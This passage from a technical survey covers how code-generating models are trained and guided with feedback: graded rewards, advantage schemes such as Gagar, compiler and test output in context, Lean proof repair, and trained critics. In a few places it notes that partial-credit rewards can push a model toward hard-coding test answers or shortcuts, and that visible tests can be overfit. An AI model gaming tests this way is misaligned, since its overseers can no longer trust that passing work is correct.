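A reward can also avoid tests altogether by using static checks, which examine code without running it. These checks can help a model write well-formed code, but they cannot show that the code is correct. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) examined such rewards in diffusion models, which write a program by refining many tokens at once rather than working from left to right. On hard problems, rewards from running the code stayed near zero for most attempts. Static checks gave steadier training. With one model, they raised accuracy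 from 53.9 to 67.1 percent on the short functions of HumanEval, but only from 14.9 to 15.5 percent on the more difficult LiveCodeBench.

### Failures above the average, passes below it

Graded rewards create another problem when a method compares attempts with their group's average. A failed attempt can score above that average, and so get a positive advantage, if the other attempts did worse, which can't happen with a pass-fail reward. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, examined a batch from early in a GRPO run and found that 18 percent of the attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

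Their remedy is to set the baseline to the group average or the lowest reward that counts as correct, whichever is higher, so that a failure always has a negative advantage. They tested this on models that judged pairs of solutions instead of writing them. Training on judgments of code gave slightly lower accuracy on code than GRPO did, 65.5 against 67.1 percent, but slightly higher accuracy on mathematics, 61.7 against 60.2 percent.

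This remedy would not transfer directly to pass rates. If only a score of 1 counts as correct, the baseline is always 1, so fully correct programs get an advantage of zero and training can only penalize failures. It would also remove the early reward for partly correct programs that the Manufactoria model needed. Rewarding the best attempt in a group of failures helps when that attempt leads toward a correct program, as it apparently did there, but does harm when it leads toward a shortcut.

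*GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct attempt can have a negative advantage when the reward adds other scores to correctness. Suppose passing the tests is worth 0.5 and style is worth up to 1. A correct program with a style score of 0.2 gets 0.7. If the failed programs in its group average 0.9 for style, training makes the correct program less likely.

### Ranking only the attempts that pass

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both errors by using tests to determine which attempts succeed and grading only those. Its method, Gagar, addresses a different gap in the pass-fail reward. Two patches to a software project can pass the same tests even though one fixes the cause in a few lines and the other rewrites unrelated code.

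Gagar uses groups that contain both passes and failures. A second model, the grader, works in a shared workspace with the project's code, all the attempts and the test results, and can run further checks. It scores each passing attempt from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% |
| Precise implementation | 25% |
| No unnecessary changes | 20% |
| No unintended side effects | 15% |
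| Consistency with the existing code | 10% |

The scores give an initial ranking, which the grader can revise if it cites evidence. Gagar then multiplies each passing attempt's advantage by a factor between 0.2 and 1, and scales up the advantages of all the passing attempts so that they add up to their original total.

For example, suppose four of 16 attempts pass. This method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each pass has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If the grader's factors for the four passes are 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, their advantages become about 1.02, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.20, which still add up to 3. The failures stay at −0.25, so even the worst passing patch has a higher advantage than any failure.

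Multiplying the rewards by the same factors before subtracting the group average would not guarantee this. If 12 of 16 attempts passed with an average factor of 0.85, the group average would be about 0.64. A passing attempt with a factor of 0.2 would then have an advantage of −0.44.

Dong and colleagues tested Gagar on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model with 310 billion parameters. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the pass-fail version's score fell from 58.5 percent at update 20 to 50.2 percent at update 28, and the researchers stopped the run. Gagar scored 62.2 percent at that point and later peaked at 63.4 percent. On SWE-bench Pro, the pass-fail version leveled off at about 59 percent, while Gagar kept rising to a peak of 62.5 percent.

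Much of the 12-point gap at update 28 comes from the collapse of the pass-fail run. Gagar's peak is about five points higher than the 58.5 percent that the pass-fail run scored at update 20. The agent's sessions also grew more slowly with Gagar, averaging 112 turns at update 28, compared with 132 in the pass-fail run. This slower growth may explain a large part of the benefit, since the pass-fail run's sessions increasingly hit the length limit as its score fell.

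The same grades were far less useful in a third version, which applied the grader's factors but did not restore the original total. This changed the balance between passes and failures, because passing attempts counted for less while failures counted as much as before. The average training attempt grew from 47,000 to 114,000 tokens in 30 updates, compared with 70,000 for the full method, and the DeepSWE score swung between 48.8 and 56.5 percent.

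### What a useful grade measures

Gagar's success is consistent with the results for pass rates because its grades only compare programs that already work. A grading mistake can lower quality somewhat, but it cannot favor a failure over a pass. A pass rate is used to estimate how close a failed program is to working, but it depends partly on which tests the developer happened to write. If eight of ten interval tests covered simple overlaps, a program could score 0.8 by handling only those. Giving credit for each test passed can also reward a program for hard-coding the answers to individual tests.

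*Beyond Binary* (2026) analyzes this dependence on the number of tests. When a reward adds up the tests passed, updates favor gains on easy tests over progress on those at the edge of the model's ability. Its proposed method corrects this imbalance and combines the partial score with the result of the whole test suite. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight and saw no improvement, although they based their weighting on another team's method that had not been fully published. Even well-chosen weights cannot distinguish a near miss from a shortcut when both pass the same tests.

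In their survey, Masud and colleagues recommend relying on test results wherever code can run and using other signals only as a supplement. They suggest giving credit for preferences such as reasoning quality only after the code passes. This is sound advice for tasks the model sometimes solves. When the model never solves a task, there are no passing attempts to rank, and Gagar discards the group. Partial credit is still worth trying in that case as a temporary aid, if higher scores lead to occasional full passes. In the Manufactoria experiments, higher scores led to full passes for one family of puzzles but not for another, and the rising pass rate alone was not enough to tell the two cases apart.

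## Compiler errors and test output as input to the agent

Even a graded score reaches only the optimizer, but diagnostic output can also go into the model's context. Researchers call this conditioning, because the probability of each token is conditional on all the text before it. If x is the task, y₁ the first draft and o₁ the output from running it, the model draws its second draft from the distribution π(y₂ | x, y₁, o₁) instead of π(y | x). For the interval function, adding the failing case [[1, 3], [3, 5]] to the context should make "<=" more likely in line 4. The model keeps revising until a draft passes the visible tests or it runs out of turns.

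A second draft can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnostic message. The agent gets another try at the task, and the system can use the pass-fail verdict alone to stop once a draft passes. To isolate the value of the message, an experiment must give the agent the same number of drafts and the same verdicts with and without it. Several well-known comparisons change more than one of these factors at once.

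### Repair models that read compiler messages

Early work trained small, specialized models to fix code that did not compile. In *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback*, Yasunaga and Liang (2020) gave their model a broken program, the compiler's first error message and the line number it reported. The model had to choose which line to rewrite, since the reported line may not be the faulty one. In one C++ program, the compiler reports an error on line 9, where the code tries to get the size of a variable, but the mistake is on line 5, which declares the variable as `char` instead of `string`.

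To get training examples, the researchers damaged working programs at random, for instance by deleting a bracket or changing a variable's type, and kept the ones that no longer compiled. They tested the model on 6,971 broken programs written by students in an introductory C course. A basic version of the model repaired 62.5 percent of them with compiler messages and 34.0 percent without.

On artificially damaged programs, however, the two versions repaired almost the same share of single errors, 70.9 and 70.8 percent. Yasunaga and Liang conclude that the model without messages had learned superficial patterns in the artificial damage that did not carry over to the students' mistakes. A repair counted as successful if the program compiled, regardless of whether it then behaved correctly.

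Compiler messages can also shape a reward. In *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) compiled each program their model wrote, cut it off at the first error and gave a reward of −1 at that point, so the code after the error was not penalized. This method uses the location of the error but not the compiler's explanation of it.

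A model could avoid every compiler error by writing a program that ends immediately. Jain and colleagues therefore added a second model to score programs that compile. It is given the program and a reference solution, and predicts which is the reference. A program earns more reward the more likely it is to be mistaken for the reference. After this training, more of the programs compiled, ran and passed tests, and the models often matched others two to eight times as large. These models write code without compiler output as input, whereas Yasunaga and Liang's model needs a new compiler message for every repair.

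### Using test output without extra training

Larger, general-purpose models can use test output without special training. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) put a few worked examples of debugging in the prompt and let each model revise its program up to ten times. Most successful sessions ended within three revisions.

The researchers compared several kinds of message. The simplest states only that the program is wrong. Another adds the test output, such as runtime errors and incorrect results. A third also asks the model to explain its code line by line before revising it. They used two benchmarks, TransCoder, which involves translating 560 C++ functions into Python, and MBPP, which has 500 short Python tasks.

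| Benchmark and message | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, no revision | 80.4% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| TransCoder, verdict only | 89.3% | 91.6% | 80.9% | 72.9% |
| TransCoder, test output | 91.6% | 92.7% | 88.8% | 76.4% |
| TransCoder, test output and explanation | 92.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 76.6% |
| MBPP, no revision | 61.4% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 47.2% |
| MBPP, verdict only | 68.2% | 70.8% | 78.8% | 50.6% |
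| MBPP, test output | 69.4% | 72.2% | 80.6% | 52.2% |
| MBPP, test output and explanation | 69.8% | 74.2% | 80.4% | 52.2% |

On MBPP, most of the improvement came from the pass-fail verdict alone, which added 3.2 to 6.8 points. The test output added another 1.2 to 1.8 points, or six to nine problems. On TransCoder, the output mattered more for some models. GPT-4, for example, gained 3.6 points from the verdict and another 7.9 from the output. Over 30 percent of the successful repairs that Chen and colleagues analyzed on this benchmark dealt with differences between C++ and Python, which are easier to notice once the program has run.

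Part of the gain on TransCoder could come from fitting the tests, because the prompt contains all ten tests for each function and the same ten determine the score. For MBPP, the prompt includes one test, and two stay hidden.

Chen and colleagues also tried the loop without running any code, so the model had to judge whether its own program was correct. With the simplest feedback message, Codex's accuracy on MBPP then fell from 61.4 to 57.6 percent, presumably because it changed programs that were already correct. Much of the value of running the tests therefore came from letting the model stop once its program passed.

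### Training on whole conversations

Gehring and colleagues went further and trained a model to use the output. The model gets up to three drafts, is shown its failures on the public tests, and receives a reward of +1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it doesn't. They trained it on about 12,700 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and tested it on 165 others.

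The evaluation problems typically have only one public test. For a wrong answer, the feedback message gives the input, the expected output and the actual output. For a crash, it gives the error trace. It also reports when a program has run out of time or memory. The model then writes a complete new program with the earlier drafts and messages still in its context. The conversation ends once a draft passes the public tests, even if that draft fails the private ones.

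The optimizer uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Before each draft, this network predicts the total reward still to come from the conversation so far. If cₜ is the conversation before draft t, V the prediction and Rᵢ the reward after draft i, the advantage is

Aₜ = (Rₜ + … + R_T) − V(cₜ)

Every token in a draft gets the same advantage. Suppose the first draft of the interval function wrongly uses "<", and the second corrects it and passes all the tests. The network might predict −0.4 before the first draft and, with the failing case in its input, +0.2 before the second. Ignoring the small penalty for moving away from the starting model, the first draft gets an advantage of 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4 and the second 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Training therefore makes the faulty first draft more likely too, because it led to a successful repair. If the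 second draft had failed, the advantages would have been −0.6 and −1.2.

PPO also limits the size of each change, so one lucky conversation has less influence on the model. It divides each token's new probability by its old one, and stops encouraging a change once that ratio is more than 20 percent away from 1 in the favored direction.

Gehring and colleagues compared three independent drafts with up to three drafts in a conversation:

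| Model | Independent drafts | Drafts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the models' solve rates with feedback and with independent attempts were within about a percentage point of each other. The models often resubmitted the same program even after receiving feedback on its errors. After training, the larger model solved almost ten percentage points more problems with feedback than without (the study's text gives 38.0 rather than 40.1 percent in one place). The smaller model got worse at independent drafts, possibly because training reinforced faulty first drafts in conversations that eventually succeeded.

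Imitation did not produce the same skill. The researchers collected 313,639 successful conversations from the 70B model and trained both models to predict the final, correct programs. The models then scored 10.0 and 27.2 percent on the test problems, slightly lower than before this training. The advantage of reinforcement learning shrank when the models could make more attempts. When the 70B model could write 100 drafts and submit ten, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 50.3 to 54.5 percent.

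### Does the model use the content of the message?

The trained models might have learned only to write a different program after each failure. To test this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the real messages with ones from an incorrect program for another problem. The conversation still ended when a draft passed the public tests, so the model could tell whether each draft had passed. The limit on drafts also stayed the same.

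Replacing real feedback with unrelated messages reduced the chance that a single conversation ended in a correct program, and the loss grew with the number of drafts allowed. The chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded fell only slightly. The models could still reach many solutions by trying varied programs, but they made fewer targeted repairs. This is good evidence that the models use the content of the feedback, although unrelated messages may also mislead them, so the difference could overstate the value of real feedback.

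In another experiment, the researchers trained the 8B model without test feedback. It reached 10.9 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for the full method and 10.5 percent for the untrained model. This version received no signal of whether a draft had passed, and it always wrote three programs, even if the first was correct. The five-point loss therefore combines the effects of removing the feedback text and the pass-fail result.

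A third experiment trained the models on single drafts and then gave them feedback during the test. The 70B model reached 32.9 percent, so single-draft training produced 5.4 of the 12.6 points that the full method gained. The 8B model reached only 10.9 percent, which was almost no gain. Practice with revision was therefore important for both models.

More test output did not always help. When the trained models received results from up to 20 tests, including private ones, with details of up to eight failures, the 70B model improved from 38.0 to 41.2 percent, while the 8B model fell from 16.0 to 14.4 percent. The 70B model's gain is hard to interpret because some of the tests whose results it saw also counted toward its score.

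### Multi-turn training since 2025

Later researchers extended this kind of training to longer tasks, such as the terminal sessions of Chang and colleagues, and paid more attention to the balance between first drafts and revisions. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step. Half of the training prompts were requests for a complete proof, and the other half were requests to correct a failed proof, with the compiler's feedback included. Each half had its own reward, so a successful correction did not reinforce the faulty proof before it.

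During training, the model's chance of solving a theorem within a fixed number of tries leveled off when it wrote only new proofs, but kept rising when it could also make corrections. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too few good corrections in earlier training stages, so it had more left to learn.

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs in real software projects, and used the size of the reward to protect its first patch. After that patch, the agent could make up to five revisions of up to 40 turns each. During training, it received the output of one official test but could not read the test's code.

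| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid patch | 0 |
| Patch fails the selected test | 0.1 |
| Passes the selected test but not the full official suite | 0.2 |
| Passes both after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes both with the first patch | 1.5 |

The extra 0.5 discourages the agent from submitting a careless first patch and waiting for the test output. With it, the agent solved 68.3 percent of SWE-bench Verified with its first patch, compared with 66.4 percent without it, and 72.6 percent after revision, compared with 71.4 percent.

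The agent trained without revisions scored 68.7 percent on its first patch and 70.3 percent when it could revise during the test. The untrained agent scored 64.1 percent when it could revise, so training without revisions accounted for 6.2 points of the full method's 8.5-point gain. Practice with feedback accounted for the other 2.3 points, a smaller share than it had for Gehring and colleagues' models in 2024, perhaps because recent models can already use test output.

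### Error messages in proof repair

Formal proofs allow a cleaner test of what error messages add to a pass-fail signal. A proof that the Lean compiler accepts is correct for the theorem as stated, so a model can't succeed by fitting a few visible examples. When a step fails, Lean reports the error and often what remains to be proved.

Lin and colleagues allowed their model up to five revisions per proof and compared giving it the full error messages with leaving them out. Without the messages, the model still knew that its proof had failed, because the system asked for a correction. Removing the messages significantly lowered the success rate on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. Removing the model's reasoning from earlier rounds while keeping its proofs lowered the rate only slightly. This experiment separates the effect of the message text from that of the pass-fail verdict better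 than Gehring and colleagues' training run without feedback.

Corrections also helped the finished model. With 32 attempts per theorem, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 88.1 percent of MiniF2F without corrections and 90.4 percent with up to two corrections per attempt. Without corrections, it needed 128 attempts per theorem to reach 90.5 percent. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from a university competition, corrections raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

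A long list of errors can be harder to use than a short one. In Lean, one mistake near the start of a file can cause dozens of errors further down. *Sage* (2026), which translates mathematical statements into Lean, found that showing a model 30 or more messages led it to rewrite parts that had been correct. The system therefore passes on only the first five messages and tells the model to start with the first. It also shows the model its earlier failed attempts, because it can otherwise alternate between two conflicting fixes.

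*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compared ways of keeping a history of earlier attempts, using Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 100 rounds per problem. The agent made fewer syntax errors when it kept its own notes on what it had learned than when it was given only its last five attempts. With the notes, a larger share of its remaining errors concerned unfinished parts of the proof.

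Error messages can also keep a model working on a bad idea. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a competition problem on which Lin and colleagues' model kept repairing a proof whose chain of intermediate claims was logically wrong. Each message led to a local fix that left the plan intact. Starting from scratch with the same amount of computation produced a valid proof. This is a single example, but the same could happen with the interval program that marks whole numbers. Its failing case is [1, 2] and [3, 4], and an agent might add a special rule for consecutive numbers when it should change the method.

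Models can also learn from a fixed collection of errors and repairs. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, made about 260,000 broken proofs from 39,492 correct ones. They replaced a theorem or a proof command with a similar one, or had a language model fill in deleted lines, and kept the results that failed to compile. After training on these examples, a four-billion-parameter model repaired 27.4 percent of the test proofs in one try, up from 1.1 percent. That model had also learned to explain each error, while a version trained only to produce the repair reached 31.2 percent.

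The results differ greatly by type of error. The table shows an eight-billion-parameter prover before and after the same training.

| How the proof was broken | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similar proof command | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| Similar theorem | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| One line written by a model | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Several lines written by a model | 19.4% | 20.8% |

The training helped with mechanical substitutions but hardly at all with errors that a language model had made while writing, which are closer to what a prover would have to repair in its own work. Yasunaga and Liang found a similar gap between artificial and real mistakes. Wang and colleagues always included the compiler's message, so their results show the effect of training on repairs but not how much of that effect depended on the message.

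### Whose tests produce the output

A proof checker comes with the task, but a programmer who reports a bug usually supplies no test for it. The agent must then write its own test, which can contain the same misunderstanding as its patch. If the agent overlooks the case of an empty list, it may repair the code for other lists, test only those and conclude that the bug is gone.

Tao and colleagues reduced this risk by having separate agents write the test and the patch. The test agent reads the bug report and writes a test without seeing any patch. The system accepts the test only if it fails on the original code. The repair agent then writes a patch and revises it using the test output, but cannot change the test. The official tests stay hidden until the end.

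In one task from the web framework Django, the code had to reject an argument of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only when the argument was not empty, so it accepted an empty list. The generated test included this case, and its output led the agent to change the condition.

The next table gives results on SWE-bench Verified for different sources of test output. The second column shows how often a source's tests were valid, meaning they failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair. The Qwen columns show results for the same repair agent before and after the training described above.

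| Source of the test output | Valid tests | GPT-5.6 repairs | Untrained Qwen repairs | Trained Qwen repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.5% | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | – | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | – | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 85.7% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 89.7% | 69.4% | 77.6% |

GPT-5.6 improved by 4.2 points with its own tests, while the untrained Qwen model did worse with its own tests than with none. Most of Qwen's tests were invalid, and the filter could not detect this. A test can fail on the faulty code because it checks for the wrong behavior, so it may also reject a correct patch. The repair agent would then receive an error message about working code and might change that code.

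The test agent first learned to imitate 5,000 sessions by a stronger model, then trained with GRPO. It received the full reward only if its test was valid, accepted every correct patch in a small collection, and rejected every incorrect one. After this training, its tests raised the untrained repair agent's score by 2.9 points, whereas before they had lowered it by 3.9. These comparisons do not hold computation equal, and writing tests and revising patches both require more of it.

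The last row of the table shows what better tests might achieve, but it probably overstates the benefit because the agent sees output from the official tests that also decide its score. In the flawed pylint task, for example, the error message would supply the function name missing from the description.

Generated tests helped much less on SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5.6's score rose from 61.6 to 62.3 percent with its own tests and to 73.4 percent with the official ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single generated test covers too little of what these tasks require. The tasks average about 14 official tests for the requested change, compared with three in SWE-bench Verified.

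The training did not teach the repair agent to recognize bad tests. Output from the untrained Qwen model's tests still lowered its score by 3.7 points, almost as much as before training. The messages it received during training had always come from an official test, so it had little reason to doubt them. Tao and colleagues also trained a version on generated tests, which reached 70.9 percent instead of 72.6. In that version, a correct patch earned a reward of only 0.1 if the generated test rejected it, so the agent had no incentive to overrule a faulty test.

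## Critiques in natural language

Test output records what a program did, and a critique adds a judgment about why the program failed or what to do next. For example, the critique of the interval function identified the faulty operator.

A critique can also identify a requirement that the program doesn't meet. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) give the example of a function that should add the three smallest positive numbers in a list. The model's program adds the three smallest numbers, positive or not. The critique explains that the program must disregard negative numbers and zero, whereas a failing test would show only a wrong total.

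Sometimes the whole approach is wrong, as in the interval program that marks whole numbers. A reviewer could recommend sorting the intervals instead of patching the failing case.

Much of what a critique adds is reasoning rather than new information, because a critic that reads the task, the code and the test output has the same evidence as the agent. Yen and colleagues tested the effect of giving the critic more information, using a benchmark that grades answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. Critiques written without the rubric helped the model meet about as many missed criteria as independent retries did, while those written with it helped the model meet many more.

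### Critiques written by people

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues used human critiques to train CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the short Python tasks of MBPP. For 321 of the 974 tasks, all 30 of the model's attempts had failed. For these tasks, annotators chose a failed program, explained what was wrong with it and wrote a minimal repair. Each example took an average of 27 minutes and cost $23, and the researchers kept 195 of them.

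The researchers used a method called imitation learning from language feedback. They first trained a copy of the model on 44 of the examples to repair programs after reading a critique. This repair model then rewrote failed programs for 128 other tasks and found a passing version for 61 percent of them. The researchers trained the original model to write 78 of these repaired programs from the task description alone, so the finished model needs no critique.

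The table shows results on 100 test tasks for models trained on different programs.

| Training programs | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions from MBPP | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Model repairs based on human critiques | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's repairs based on its own critiques | 25% | 59% |

Training on model repairs based on human critiques did only three points better than training on repairs written by people. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on corrected versions of the model's own programs, whoever corrects them. Training on the reference solutions lowered pass@1, perhaps because they were less like the code the model normally writes.

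The content of the critiques mattered for repairs. Before training, the model's pass@10 on its failed tasks was 13.8 percent with the matching critiques and 4.0 percent when the researchers shuffled the critiques among tasks. After training, the repair model did worse when a critique listed more bugs.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, was a poor substitute for the annotators. Of 50 sampled critiques it wrote, 14 percent identified nothing to fix and 8 percent were irrelevant. Its repairs were often correct even when its critique was wrong, so a correct repair does not prove that the critique was right.

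### Models that criticize their own code

In self-repair, the model writes the critique instead of a human annotator. When a program fails, the model explains why and then writes a new version. This uses computation that could have gone into fresh attempts, so *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches with an equal number of programs. If the model writes n first drafts and r repairs of each, the baseline is the chance that at least one of n + n × r independent programs passes. All tests were visible, so the comparison does not measure test overfitting.

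On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4's pass rate using self-repair with ten first drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times its pass rate with 20 independent programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it was only 0.97 times the pass rate with 22 independent programs. More first drafts make it more likely that one of them is close to correct.

Self-repair raised GPT-3.5's pass rate on APPS only slightly overall, but by up to 34 percent in relative terms on the hardest problems. Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict when self-repair would help. Stronger models repair more programs on easy tasks, but fresh attempts also succeed more often on those tasks. The trends were similar when the budget was measured in tokens, including those used for critiques, instead of programs.

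The researchers suspected that poor critiques were limiting repair, so they had a stronger model write the critiques while the weaker one still wrote the code. With GPT-4's critiques, GPT-3.5 did better at every budget than when it critiqued and repaired its own code or wrote independent programs. This supports their suspicion, but it does not show that the arrangement is efficient, because they did not compare it with having GPT-4 write the programs.

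For the last experiment, 16 people with programming experience wrote critiques of 40 failed GPT-4 programs, two per program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each critique, and did the same with its own critiques. The table shows how often the repairs passed.

| Problem difficulty | GPT-4's critiques | Human critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
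| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the 80 human ones. Only two human critiques contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was rarely copying a solution from them. People proposed large changes in 23 critiques and GPT-4 did in 18, but among the critiques that seemed correct, the shares were nearly equal, at 29 percent for people and 27 percent for GPT-4. Accuracy therefore probably explains more of the gap than a preference for large changes. Seven human critiques expressed uncertainty, and none of GPT-4's did.

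Newer models are better at using error feedback to fix their code. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair, in which a model makes up to five successive attempts with error feedback, with five independent attempts on HumanEval. Of four models from 2024 and 2025, three did at least as well with repair, and the exception had eight billion parameters. Repair also used 11 to 54 percent fewer tokens.

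Small models still seem to do better when they start over than when they repair their own code. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that independent attempts outperformed self-repair in Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), İşcan studied even smaller models and replaced the error information in some prompts with a placebo, text of the same form but without the useful content. On 40 difficult cases with four tries each, the models passed the public tests in 10 cases with the real information and in 12 with the placebo. The sample is too small to show that the two are equivalent, but nothing in the results suggests that the models used the content.

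### Training a model to explain its bugs

In *LEDEX*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to better explain and repair bugs without using human annotators. They gave GPT-3.5 about 40,800 incorrect programs, each with its task and test output, and had it explain the bug and write a repair. They kept an explanation only if its repair passed the tests, which left 13,735 examples.

The models first learned to imitate these examples, then trained with reinforcement learning. Repairs earned reward for passing tests and for resembling known correct repairs, while explanations earned it for resembling explanations that had led to correct repairs. Neither the filter nor the reward directly checks whether an explanation is true. InstructGPT sometimes repaired code correctly after a wrong critique, which suggests that some false explanations would pass the filter.

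The table shows how often one repair fixed a failed program, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained, explains first | Trained, repairs directly | Trained, explains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-15B | 6.41% | 17.50% | 17.59% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8.10% | 19.95% | 20.84% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 11.97% | 22.58% | 23.50% |

Training at least roughly doubled the success rate, but writing an explanation before the repair added less than one point. Chen, Lin and colleagues also saw only small gains in 2023 when they asked untrained models to explain their code. The explanations could still have helped during training, because the same trained model produced the results in the last two columns.

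Developers found StarCoder's explanations more useful after training, rating them 2.76 out of 5, up from 1.73. They rated GPT-3.5's explanations 3.21.

Practice at judging code can also improve a model's own programs. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewarded a four-billion-parameter model for correct critiques as well as correct programs. The model scored 59.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training only on critiques produced a lower score than ordinary reinforcement learning, since the benchmark tests program writing.

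### Rewarding a critic when the revision passes

Many systems use one model both to write code and to criticize it, although Tayal and colleagues report that dedicated critics consistently do better. Training a critic requires a way to score its critiques. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) score each critique by testing the program revised in response to it. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and a second model, the generator, whose weights stay fixed, revises the program once for each critique. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.

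Suppose the critic writes 16 critiques of the interval function, and four of them lead to a passing revision. GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1.73 and the other 12 an advantage of −0.58. The critic thus learns from pass-fail results which kinds of advice the generator can use, without anyone grading the critiques. It can still receive credit for a wrong diagnosis if the generator happens to find the right fix.

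Xie and colleagues based both the critic and the generator on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They first trained the critic to imitate critiques that a model had written with access to test results, then trained it with this reward on 18,820 problems. In use, the critic receives only the task and the program. The next table gives results on CodeContests. The last two columns show the percentage of all problems on which the revision fixed a wrong program and the percentage on which it broke a correct one.

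| Feedback | Solved | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test output | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Self-critique with test output | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Self-critique without test output | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Same critic, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

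With the same test output, writing a critique before the repair raised the score by 2.8 points. Nearly half of this gain came from leaving correct programs unchanged, which a system could also do by stopping once the tests pass. The rest came from better repairs. The trained critic reached the same score without running any code. After imitation training alone, it fixed more programs but also broke more, and reinforcement learning reduced the number it broke.

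The critic also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o, which went from 20.6 to 25.5 percent on CodeContests after five rounds. GPT-4o's own critiques left it at 20.6 percent. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored lower after one round with the trained critic (33.4 percent) than with the untrained Qwen critic (35.4 percent). When Qwen was the generator, the trained critic's advice also raised the share of programs that ran out of time on that benchmark, from 10.5 percent of first drafts to 16.6 percent of revisions.

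### Advice during a long session

An agent repairing a software project may need advice long before it finishes a patch. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critic models with four and eight billion parameters to read an agent's session every five or ten steps. The critics check for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and give a sentence or two of general guidance. They are instructed not to provide code or commands, because the agent is usually better at writing them.

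The critics learned by imitating Claude Opus 4.6, and the agents' weights never changed. The smaller critic then had a second stage of training. It wrote ten critiques at a given point in a session, a judge model picked the best and the worst, and training made the best more likely relative to the worst.

This table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each agent solved, using the better of the two intervals for each critic.

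| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

The trained critic helped every agent, while the untrained one made GPT-OSS-120B worse. In one successful session, the agent kept running an editing command that inserted another copy of the same method each time. The critic identified the repetition and recommended rewriting the file in a different way.

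Some of the gain came from getting agents to finish. On its own, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch within its 150 steps on 36 percent of tasks. With the trained critic, which receives a reminder late in the session to recommend submission, the agent submitted one on 79 percent. All six agents were weak by current standards, so the results do not show how much such a critic would help an agent that already solves most of these tasks.

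Gandhi and colleagues again used a judge model to rate the guidance in a sample of 132 critiques. Opus's guidance was both correct and specific in 67 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for the small critic after imitation training alone. Another 53 percent of the small critic's critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18 percent recommended a wrong step.

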